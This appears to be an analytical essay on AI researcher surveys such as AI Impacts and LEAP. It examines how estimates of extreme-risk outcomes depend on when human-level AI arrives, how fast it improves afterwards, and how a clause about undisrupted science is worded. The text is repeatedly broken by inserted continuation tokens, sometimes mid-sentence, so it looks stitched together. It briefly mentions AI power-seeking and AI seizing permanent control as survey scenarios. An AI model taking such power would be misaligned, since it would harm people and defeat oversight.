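Researchers may not realise how much their predicted dates for HLMI differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, 44% chose "not much" and 10% chose "a lot". Just 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI or something similar would be developed, so the dates behind most impact answers are probably rough guesses.

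### Earlier dates, same median

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome did not change, and the mean fell. These changes alone don't show that researchers see no connection between the risk and the date.

The forecast dates really did move earlier. Grace and colleagues compared respondents in both years who had given the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing. After they discarded the most extreme answers, the average had fallen by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The four venues added in 2023 did not cause the drop, since their authors' dates differed from those of NeurIPS and ICML authors by only about three months.

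But the unchanged median is weak evidence about how researchers connect dates and risk. In Ana and Ben's example, moving ten points of probability from the latest period to the earliest raises the answer by 1.8 points. The increase would be smaller for a respondent who sees less danger at every date, and rounding to 5% could easily hide it. The chance of a very early arrival also changed less than the 13-year shift suggests, because the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved by only two years. If researchers mainly fear HLMI that arrives within a few years, they had little reason to revise their answers.

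The fall in the mean is harder to reconcile with a simple link between early arrival and danger, because earlier forecasts should then have raised the mean. Respondents in 2023 may have seen less danger in AI arriving at any given date than those in 2022 did, by enough to outweigh their earlier forecasts. The differences in venues and completion rates may also have lowered the mean. Or some respondents may think early arrival is safer.

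Views about impact had already changed between 2016 and 2022, although the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome halved, and the share of researchers giving "extremely bad" at least even odds tripled. But these are comparisons between groups, so they cannot show whether a researcher who comes to expect HLMI sooner also comes to think it more dangerous.

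### An experiment already in the data

AI Impacts has unintentionally collected data for a better test. Its survey software randomly assigns each respondent a format for the questions about dates. In 2023, respondents who gave years for set probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Grace (2022) reported a similar gap for the previous round, 29 years versus 46.

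Because the date format is assigned at random, the two halves should hold the same opinions on average before they start. AI Impacts confirms that each respondent keeps the same date format throughout and that the other random assignments are independent of one another. If thinking about early dates makes people report a higher risk, the half that named years should give higher answers to the impact question. This test works only if respondents see the date questions before the impact question.

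An analyst can estimate from Adamczewski's figures how large a difference to look for. The median respondent among those who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median among those who named probabilities was 30%. With the same illustrative risks as before (10% for arrival within 20 years and 2% afterwards), the impact answers would be 6% and 4.4%. Many people would round both to 5%, so an analyst should compare means, or the shares giving at least 10%, as well as medians.

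A clear difference would be good evidence that dates influence risk estimates. Finding no difference would be ambiguous, because the format may change the numbers people write down without changing when they really expect HLMI. In that case, they would have no reason to change their risk answers.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison, or any analysis of AI Impacts respondents' dates against their own risk estimates. Grace and colleagues report the effect of format only on dates, and Adamczewski's reanalysis is about forecast dates. AI Impacts has released anonymised data and Adamczewski's code is open source, so access isn't the obstacle.

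### Do people who expect HLMI early worry more?

Outside the AI Impacts surveys, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) compares each respondent's expected AGI date with their risk estimate. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Their median date for AGI, defined as the ability to automate more than 90% of jobs, was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Those who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risks (the correlation between date and risk was −0.25).

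That relationship is loose, with dates accounting for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to zero. The choice of whom to invite could also have distorted the correlation. One commenter on the survey pointed out that people who expect AGI in the distant future are less likely to become AI safety leaders. Every respondent put the 50% date between 2027 and 2045, so the poll includes nobody like Ben. Such a narrow range of dates also tends to weaken a correlation.

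Group differences within the 2023 AI Impacts survey are no clearer. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Their median answer was no different on the impact question but higher on the extinction questions, so only the extinction answers suggest a link between earlier dates and higher risk. Education and location could also affect views of risk independently of dates.

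Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a much clearer case of early dates and high risk estimates occurring together. Of the 421 people who made predictions in the 2025 AI Digest survey, half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Among AI Impacts' 2023 respondents, only 38% gave a chance of 10% or more.

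This contrast is weak evidence that risk estimates depend on when people expect HLMI. The AI Digest found most of its forecasters through its posts on X and its newsletter, so it drew on people who already followed the debate about AI risk. They may expect HLMI early and fear it because they absorbed both ideas from the same community. The forecasters were also mostly junior. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of people who expected HLMI before 2030 with those of the rest. Comparing the same two groups' risk estimates would be more informative than comparing the whole sample with AI Impacts' respondents.

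Some experts treat a distant date as a reason not to worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement with this statement correlated strongly with their other beliefs about AI. But the statement is about priorities, so a researcher could agree with it while thinking that AGI will arrive in 2100 with a 20% risk of catastrophe.

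### Questions that fix the date

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of the problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) by describing different rates of progress and asking for the risk in each. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked panel members for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

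| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For both 2050 and 2100, the median is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. This is the best available evidence that experts see a large difference between early and late arrival, and it makes Ana and Ben's example look reasonable. But the medians can't be used as the risks in their table. In the slow scenario, human-level AI might arrive in 2040, in 2090 or never, and the 2% averages over all those possibilities. Part of the gap between 2% and 10% therefore reflects doubt about whether such AI will exist this century. The rapid scenario also combines an early date with fast progress, which could affect the risk separately.

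The outcomes being estimated also differ. LEAP's outcome would include a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, even if civilisation later recovered, but not a permanent loss of control without mass deaths.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario in an earlier LEAP wave has respondents imagine something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If that criticism also applies to the 2026 question, respondents might consider a world of truly slow progress safer still, and the fivefold gap would understate the difference.

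Other questions include a date in the condition. The philanthropic Future Fund ran an essay prize in 2022, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. Both concerned the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. This condition excludes AGI developed after 2070, whereas "at some point" includes it.

Some extinction estimates set a deadline for the catastrophe, which is easy to confuse with a deadline for the arrival of AI. AI Impacts' third extinction variant, for example, covers only extinction within 100 years. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* warns against comparing estimates directly and cites two well-known individual estimates that also have deadlines for the catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate covered only catastrophes before 2070. Toby Ord's covered the next 100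 years, although Ord thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would arrive later.

The example of Ana and Ben shows how much the two deadlines matter. For simplicity, it assumes that both are certain HLMI will come and that any catastrophe would follow immediately.

| What they estimate | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, if HLMI exists at some point | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Risk, if HLMI arrives by 2060 | 15.5% | 11% |
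| Catastrophe from HLMI by 2060 | 12.4% | 4.4% |

In the middle row, Ben excludes the 60% chance of a late arrival and divides what remains by 40%: (2.0 + 2.4) / 0.40 = 11%. Setting a deadline for arrival nearly doubles his answer, and setting one for the catastrophe lowers it, even though his beliefs stay the same. The arrival deadline also brings his answer closer to Ana's. They still disagree because the condition allows any arrival date up to 2060, and she considers an arrival before 2035 much more likely than he does.

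### Reading the 2023 answers in late 2026

AI has since passed some milestones much earlier than experts expected. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents predicted that AI would write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

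Success in mathematics doesn't mean HLMI is equally close, because HLMI must also do physical work. One of the AI safety leaders polled in February 2026 expected robots to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. Forecasts still vary widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. Even Erdil's date is seven years earlier than the survey's 50% date for HLMI, although the definitions differ.

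A respondent who held Ben's dates in 2023 and has since adopted Ana's should now answer 12.8% instead of 5.6%, if his view of the danger at each date hasn't changed. But it may have changed, because in 2023 he had to guess how developers and governments would behave in the years before an early arrival. He has now seen three of those years, and they could have reassured or alarmed him.

Nobody can make this correction to the survey's 5%, because AI Impacts did not ask for the risk at each arrival date. The published answers set only loose limits. If a respondent was sure that HLMI would come and agreed with the combined 2023 forecast of when, she gave it a 20% chance of arriving by 2031. If she also answered 5% for extinction risk, arrival by 2031 can account for at most 5 percentage points, so she put the risk from HLMI arriving that early at no more than 5% / 0.20, or 25%. She may also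 have put it at zero and attributed all the risk to later arrivals. For arrival by 2047, to which she gave a 50% chance, the upper limit is 10%.

LEAP's members can revise their estimates more easily because they gave separate figures for slow and rapid progress. Leaving aside the panel's middle scenario, someone who accepts the two medians for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the overall risk at 4%. If new evidence leads them to raise that chance to 60%, their estimate rises to 6.8%.

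## Does the answer depend on how fast AI improves afterwards?

HLMI is a minimum standard. A machine that did every task slightly better and more cheaply than a person would meet it, and so would one that outperformed the whole scientific profession. The impact question doesn't specify how far beyond human level AI goes, or how quickly it gets there (its takeoff speed). Respondents must guess both, because the "overall impact" of HLMI "in the long run" includes the effects of whatever HLMI leads to. Their answers therefore average over fast and slow takeoffs, just as they average over arrival dates.

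### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts asks about takeoff separately. In 2023 it asked 879 people, just under a third of its respondents, one of three questions each. According to its results page, two of the questions assume that HLMI will exist and ask what will follow within two years and within thirty.

| What might follow HLMI | Answers | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
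|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, e.g. tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

Only one of these four medians has changed since 2016. The chance of vastly better AI within 30 years was 50% then.

On the remaining question, 299 people disagreed widely about whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

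| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

It is equally true that 53% gave the argument about even odds or better and that 71% gave it about even odds or worse. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence. (Their journal article includes a chart of these answers with the percentage ranges in reverse order, so that "quite likely" stands beside 0–20%.)

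In these questions, AI counts as "vastly better" if it is either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine only slightly more capable than a person would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. The 10% median therefore covers the chance of machines like that as well as the chance of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's.

Respondents also have to start counting from HLMI, but AI might transform research well before machines can do every physical task. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI takes over, because it is mostly digital and has clear measures of success. But of the four occupations AI Impacts named, the 2023 respondents expected AI researcher to become automatable last, after surgeon. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion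 before HLMI could reasonably give a low chance of a further tenfold speed-up after it.

### What a 5% answer could conceal

Let F stand for a fast takeoff, here meaning that AI becomes vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. With E for an extremely bad impact and H for the existence of HLMI, as before,

P(E|H) = P(E|H and F) × P(F|H) + P(E|H and not F) × P(not F|H).

Suppose a respondent gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, puts the risk of extinction at 2% if takeoff is slower, and gives 5% as her overall answer. The slower futures contribute 0.90 × 2%, or 1.8 percentage points. The other 3.2 points must come from fast takeoff, so she puts the risk in that case at 3.2% / 0.10, or 32%.

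Many other pairs of beliefs produce the same 5%. The last column of the table shows what each respondent should answer after raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 50%.

| Risk if takeoff is slower | Risk if takeoff is fast | Overall answer now | Answer if a fast takeoff has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 32% | 5% | 17% |
| 4% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
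| 5.6% | 0% | 5% | 2.8% |

If a respondent puts the overall risk at 5% and the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%, they can put the risk given a fast takeoff at 50% at most, and only if they see no risk in slower takeoffs. The limit is lower for likelier events. If they give vastly better AI a 60% chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI, they can put the risk in that case no higher than 8.3%.

Recent research gives reason to reconsider the chance of a fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues analyse what would happen once AI does all AI research. Their analysis uses the returns to research effort, r, which weighs the growing workforce of AI researchers against the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress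 would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

A shortage of computing power for experiments might also prevent an explosion, though the evidence is mixed. Training time could be another obstacle, since a large model can take three months or more to train. The calculation covers only progress in AI, whereas AI Impacts asks about technology in general. Physical experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow progress in other fields even if AI improved very quickly.

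### Would a fast takeoff be more dangerous?

Chan and colleagues give three reasons to think so. Society would have less time to adapt, especially where AI speeds up threats more than defences. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Humans would also do less of the research, and could lose the chance and the expertise to notice when AI systems go wrong. Finally, a state or company with a small lead could quickly turn it into a decisive one.

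They also consider reasons for doubt. AI could speed up safety research along with everything else. Machines might also surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so generally, which would give society some warning.

Researchers who have studied the automation of AI research tend to think it is dangerous. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. But the interviewers found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, so the sample isn't representative of the field. Most of AI Impacts' respondents had thought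 much less about such questions.

### Why the medians can't be combined

The formula is valid only for one person's beliefs, and the person with the middle answer to one survey question may not have the middle answer to another. Combining the survey's 10% median for a fast takeoff and 5% median for an extremely bad outcome with a guessed 2% risk for slower takeoffs gives a 32% risk if takeoff is fast, but that figure may not reflect what AI researchers believe. An example with three imaginary researchers shows how large the error can be.

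| | Chance of fast takeoff | Risk if fast | Risk if slower | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Finn | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gita | 50% | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 2% | 5% |

The median chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, the median risk if takeoff is slower is 2%, and the median overall risk is 5%, as in the earlier example. Putting these medians into the formula gives a 32% risk if takeoff is fast, but none of the three respondents puts that risk above 12%. Using means wouldn't solve the problem, because the mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means.

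The open data could provide a better answer. Nearly everyone answered the impact question, so for each takeoff question there are nearly 300 people who answered both. If they all put the risk at 32% for a fast takeoff and 2% otherwise, those who gave a fast takeoff a 5% chance would answer 3.5% on the impact question, and those who gave it a 50% chance would answer 17%. If they thought speed didn't affect the risk, the two groups would give similar answers. With 282 people, an analyst could distinguish a correlation as small as about 0.12 from chance.

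Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt, because people who are generally alarmed about AI may both expect a fast takeoff and see more danger at any speed. Gita and Eva would be an example if Gita's risk for slower takeoffs were higher too. The direct solution is to ask each person for the chance of a fast takeoff, the risk if it happens and the risk if it doesn't. AI Impacts could check the overall risk implied by those three numbers against the person's answer to the existing question.

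### A misleading heading

Müller and Bostrom put the heading "The impact of superintelligence" over answers to a question that assumed only human-level AI (HLMI), which blurred the distinction between the two. They had asked separately how soon after HLMI there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years.

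The heading matters because some respondents must have included futures in which AI stays near human level. Suppose one of them thought there was a 60% chance that superintelligence would ever follow HLMI, and put the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it did and 5% if it didn't. She would answer 17%, but a reader who trusted the heading would mistake this for her estimate of the risk from superintelligence, which is 25%. Müller and Bostrom's conclusion, that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and "quite possibly bad for humanity", has the same flaw.

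Müller and Bostrom's survey has one advantage over AI Impacts'. Everyone received both questions, and the raw data are online, so anyone can compare each person's answers. The group results suggest the answers may be linked. The median chance of superintelligence within two years was 15% among people from the AGI conferences and 10% among those from the philosophy conference, but 5% in both technical groups, which also gave lower probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. But there were only four groups, and they differed in many other ways, so these results are only a reason to look at the individual answers.

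### Safety, power, control and regulation

Respondents also have to guess about other things that may shape the effects of HLMI, such as whether researchers learn to make these systems do what people want, whether the systems seek power, who controls them and what governments allow. AI Impacts has asked about some of these subjects, but it has not asked respondents to estimate the risk under each possibility.

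In the 2023 survey, 57% of respondents thought that giving highly advanced AI the right objectives was harder than other problems in AI, and 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Neither figure is a forecast of whether that research will succeed.

Power-seeking is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. In contrast, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, according to Grace and colleagues.

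Doubts about power-seeking may be one reason why the median risk isn't higher, but the two are only loosely connected. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance only by 2047, four years after the date in the traits question, and power-seeking could emerge later. An obedient system could also do enormous harm in the wrong hands. About 73% of respondents thought each of two scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern: authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use.

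A 5% estimate may be an average of the risks with and without strict regulation. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an even chance that governments will regulate AI strictly, and puts the risk at 1% if they do and 9% if they don't. Her answer is 5%, but she doesn't believe the risk is 5% under either policy. A researcher who answers 1% may think AI is harmless, or may trust other people to take the danger seriously.

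Researchers' policy preferences can't fill this gap. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. But among researchers who want a slowdown, those who expect one may give a lower risk estimate than those who expect governments to refuse.

### Should the question fix these things?

The open wording suits anyone who wants to know how worried AI researchers are overall. Respondents can include every route to a bad outcome, even ones the survey's designers never considered. They also don't have to assume a takeoff speed they think impossible. Answers based on such an assumption would be as fragile as a sceptic's answers about HLMI. AI Impacts has also asked the same question since 2016, so changing it would make the survey rounds harder to compare.

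Detailed scenarios may match the future only in part, and survey results about them can be hard to summarise. In LEAP's rapid scenario for 2030, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The real 2030 may include only some of these achievements. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives 23% as the average expert's probability for the rapid scenario, but a commenter argues that this misreports the experts' responses.

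Questions that leave the speed of improvement open are much less useful for decisions than questions that specify it. A government considering limits on automated AI research needs to know how much of the risk comes from a fast takeoff, and with an overall estimate of 5%, that could be almost all of the risk or none of it. Specifying the speed would also help to explain disagreements. If one researcher answers 5% and another 17%, they may disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is or about how dangerous it would be. Measurements of AI research could help to settle the first disagreement, but the second is far harder to test in advance.

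AI Impacts could get most of the benefits of both approaches by keeping its current question about impact for everyone and also asking a few hundred randomly chosen respondents to estimate the risk separately for fast and slow takeoffs.

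## What does the "no major negative disruption" clause cover?

A war, a pandemic or a law could interrupt AI research before anyone builds HLMI. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore major interruptions when they estimate the date of HLMI, but not when they estimate how good or bad its effects will be. The answers to the two questions therefore cover different sets of possible futures.

### Where the clause appears

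In the 2022 questionnaire, respondents read an instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" just before they give dates for HLMI. The instruction begins "For the purposes of this question" and appears in both formats of the timing question. AI Impacts used it in the same two places in 2016. It does not appear anywhere else in either questionnaire, including with the questions about occupations, individual tasks, takeoff, impact or extinction.

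The layout supports the view that the clause applies only to dates. AI Impacts repeats the full definition of HLMI, including the jury member example, above the impact question, but does not repeat the clause.

On its page for the 2022 survey, AI Impacts warns twice that the HLMI dates depend on undisrupted science, but it attaches no such warning to the answers about HLMI's impact. Grace and colleagues likewise introduce the 2023 date for HLMI with the words "If science continues undisrupted," but when they describe the impact question, they mention only the assumption that HLMI is built.

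Some respondents may still picture HLMI as the product of uninterrupted research, because they read the clause a few minutes earlier in another question about HLMI.

### Where it came from

The clause derives from a survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran of 35 people at a 2011 conference. According to Müller and Bostrom, that survey's question about dates began, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom wanted results they could compare with earlier polls, so they kept a similar assumption but reworded it, and AI Impacts later copied their wording exactly. Müller and Bostrom too attached the assumption only to the question about dates. Their questions about superintelligence and long-run impact assumed only that HLMI would exist.

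Müller and Bostrom don't explain the clause in their account of how they designed the questions, but an example shows why it is useful. Suppose a researcher is certain that HLMI would be built by 2080 if science continued undisrupted, but sees a 15% chance that a nuclear war will permanently end research first. Without the clause, her probability of HLMI never rises above 85%, so she has to answer "never" when asked for the year it reaches 90%. With the clause, she can name a year that reflects how hard she thinks HLMI is to build, leaving out her views on nuclear war.

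### What counts as a disruption?

The 2011 wording specified a cause (a global catastrophe) and an effect (a halt to progress). The current wording specifies neither, which makes it broader and vaguer. The table gives a plausible reading of both versions for five events that might happen before HLMI.

| Event before HLMI | "Global catastrophe halts progress" | "Major negative disruption" |
|---|---|---|
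| Nuclear war destroys most universities and chip factories | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Pandemic closes laboratories for a year | Allow for it, because progress only slows | Unclear, because the interruption is worldwide but brief |
| Governments ban advanced AI | Allow for it, because a ban is not a catastrophe | Unclear, because the rest of science continues |
| Leading countries negotiate a pause | Allow for it | Unclear, because supporters wouldn't call it negative |
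| AI short of HLMI causes a disaster that kills millions | Ignore it only if progress halts | Ignore it if research suffers badly |

The word "human" is also ambiguous. If AI systems gradually took over research, human scientific activity might shrink while science sped up. Respondents are unlikely to call that a negative disruption, but a literal reader could object that human scientific activity had not continued.

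These differences could change the answers noticeably. Suppose a respondent sees a 25% chance of a long international pause, and thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of existing by 2060 without a pause and a 20% chance with one. If she counts a pause as a disruption, she ignores that possibility and answers 60%. If she doesn't, she answers 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Readers can't tell from her answer alone which interpretation she used.

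In 2016 AI Impacts also invited some respondents to comment on how they had interpreted the timing question, but its results page doesn't include those comments.

### A worked example

The mismatch between the two questions causes problems when someone combines their answers. Suppose a respondent, Hana, thinks science has an 80% chance of continuing undisrupted. She thinks HLMI will arrive by 2100 or never, and that it would be more dangerous after a disruption, perhaps because a war would leave governments desperate and safety research neglected.

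| | Chance | Chance of HLMI in that case | Chance of both | Risk if HLMI exists | Adds to overall risk from HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisrupted science | 80% | 90% | 72% | 4% | 2.88 points |
| Disrupted science | 20% | 40% | 8% | 14% | 1.12 points |
| Total | 100% | 80% | 80% | 5% | 4 points |

Hana's correct answer to the timing question is a 90% chance of HLMI by 2100, because the clause requires her to ignore disruptions. Her correct answer to the impact question is 5%, because she sees an 80% chance that HLMI is built and a 4% chance that it is built and the outcome is extremely bad (0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05).

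Hana's probability of HLMI followed by an extremely bad result is her overall 80% chance of HLMI times 5%, or 4%. Multiplying her two survey answers, 90% and 5%, gives 4.5%, which is wrong because the 90% covers only futures with undisrupted science, while the 5% covers every future with HLMI. Hana never reports the 80%, because the survey doesn't ask for it.

If Hana carries the clause over to the impact question, she answers 4% instead of 5%. Her overall risk is also 4%, but only by coincidence. If she put the risk after a disruption at 24% instead of 14%, her correct answer to the impact question would be 6% and her overall risk would be 4.8%, but she would still answer 4% if she carried the clause over.

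The size of this mistake depends on the share of HLMI futures that include a disruption and how much more dangerous HLMI is in those futures. For Hana, futures with disrupted science make up 8 of the 80 percentage points she assigns to HLMI, or 10%, and the risk in them is 10 percentage points higher. Carrying the clause over therefore lowers her answer by 0.10 × 10, or one percentage point. Many respondents would round away a difference that small.

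The mistake can also raise an answer. Suppose another respondent has the same probabilities for disruption and HLMI, but she imagines the disruption as a negotiated pause that gives safety research time to catch up. She puts the risk at 5.4% without a pause and 1.4% with one, so her correct answer is also 5%. If she carries the clause over and ignores the pause, she answers 5.4%.

### Catastrophes before HLMI

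The impact question doesn't include the clause, but it assumes that HLMI will exist, which rules out some disruptions. Respondents must leave out futures in which humanity dies out before building HLMI, but not those in which a war delays HLMI by 30 years.

Hana's beliefs can be represented as 100 equally likely futures. HLMI arrives in 80 of them, and four of those 80 end extremely badly. In this example, humanity dies out first in three of the other 20, once in a nuclear war and twice from viruses that someone designed with the help of AI that fell short of HLMI. Hana's answer to the impact question is 4/80, or 5%, and it would be the same if humanity died out in none or all of those 20 futures.

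A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results argued that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or FAOL, so forecasts of those milestones are little help in judging how close such AI is. The argument was about dates, but it applies to the impact question too. Because HLMI must also do physical work, an AI system could be very dangerous long before it met the definition.

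The extinction questions can include such a disaster, because they don't mention HLMI. The timing question probably excludes it, since a disaster on that scale would surely count as a major disruption to science.

Greater danger before HLMI can even lower the answer to the impact question. The respondent in the earlier example thought society was as likely to be careless as cautious, and put the risk from HLMI at 18% if it is careless and 2% if it is cautious. If every society reaches HLMI, her answer is 10%. Out of 100 futures, 50 are careless. If weaker AI destroys humanity in 30 of those before HLMI is built, HLMI arrives in the 50 cautious futures and the remaining 20 careless ones. An extremely bad result then follows in 1 cautious future and 3.6 careless ones, or 6.6% of the 70. Her answer falls by about a third, while the total chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 10% to 34.6%.

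A catastrophe short of extinction is harder to classify. Suppose AI less advanced than HLMI took permanent control from humans and later built machines that met the definition of HLMI. The assumption in the impact question would be true, but the damage would already have happened. Respondents estimate "the overall impact of this", meaning the existence of HLMI, so a careful reader might not count earlier damage. Others would surely put such a future under "extremely bad".

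### The 70-year gap between tasks and jobs

Respondents who give dates for full automation of labour (FAOL) don't see the clause, and their dates are far later than those for HLMI. Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts:

| Round | 50% chance of FAOL by | Years later than HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL by | Years later than HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2138 | 77 | 2036 | 11 |
| 2022 | 2164 | 104 | 2050 | 21 |
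| 2023 | 2116 | 69 | 2037 | 10 |

The gap is odd because FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest that it may be a framing effect (a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter) or that respondents may see tasks and jobs as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They also note that only the HLMI question includes the clause, and that only the FAOL question follows a series of questions about particular occupations.

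The missing clause could explain some of the gap, because people who have to allow for wars and collapses should expect automation later. But explaining the whole gap would require an implausibly high chance of disruption. Suppose HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and a disruption made it impossible within the period in question. If respondents gave the event an 80% chance without disruption and a 50% chance overall, they would have to put the chance of disruption at 37.5% (1 − 50/80). If automation were still possible after a disruption, that figure would have to be even higher.

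The table shows this calculation for three periods. The 2016 figures are medians that AI Impacts published for people who gave probabilities for set years. The 2023 chances of HLMI come from Adamczewski's reanalysis, in which the combined forecast reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110.

| Survey and period | Chance of HLMI, with the clause | Chance of FAOL, without it | Chance of disruption needed to explain the gap |
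|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 2023, by 2037 | More than 20% | 10% | More than 50% |
| 2023, by 2116 | More than 80% | 50% | More than 37.5% |

These figures are rough because they treat group forecasts as one person's beliefs, but the first is so extreme that this hardly matters. Very few researchers can have been almost certain in 2016 that science would collapse within 20 years. The two 2023 figures also follow an unlikely pattern, since a longer period leaves more time for a disruption, although it also leaves more time to recover from one.

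The questions about occupations are a better explanation. Respondents in the FAOL group first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Before they reach FAOL, they also name an occupation they expect to be among the last that machines could take over, and give dates for it. In 2016, AI Impacts found that respondents' median dates for FAOL nearly matched those for the occupation they had just named.

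| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| HLMI, asked of other people | 15 | 40 | 100 |

Someone who has just written that one job won't be automated for 100 years can hardly say that all jobs will be automated in 40. People asked directly about HLMI were not prompted to think of the hardest job. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the hardest, followed by jobs in the sciences, so many were apparently thinking about work like their own.

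The clause may still account for some of the gap. The simplest test would be to omit it for a random half of the respondents asked about HLMI, but Grace and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Respondents who never saw the clause

Everyone receives the impact question, including the people who gave dates for FAOL. In 2023, they made up about 31% of those who gave usable dates for either milestone. They never saw the clause, so they could not have carried it over to the impact question.

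The clause can influence answers to the impact question only if respondents read it first. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts labels both the HLMI and FAOL pages "1 of 7" and the impact page "3 of 7", and the 2016 printout has the same numbering. This strongly suggests that respondents saw one of the two sets of date questions and then, two steps later, the impact question. However, AI Impacts notes that its 2022 export doesn't preserve the survey's flow, so the numbering doesn't fully show the path respondents took. AI Impacts also says it made some changes to the order and flow for the 2023 survey.

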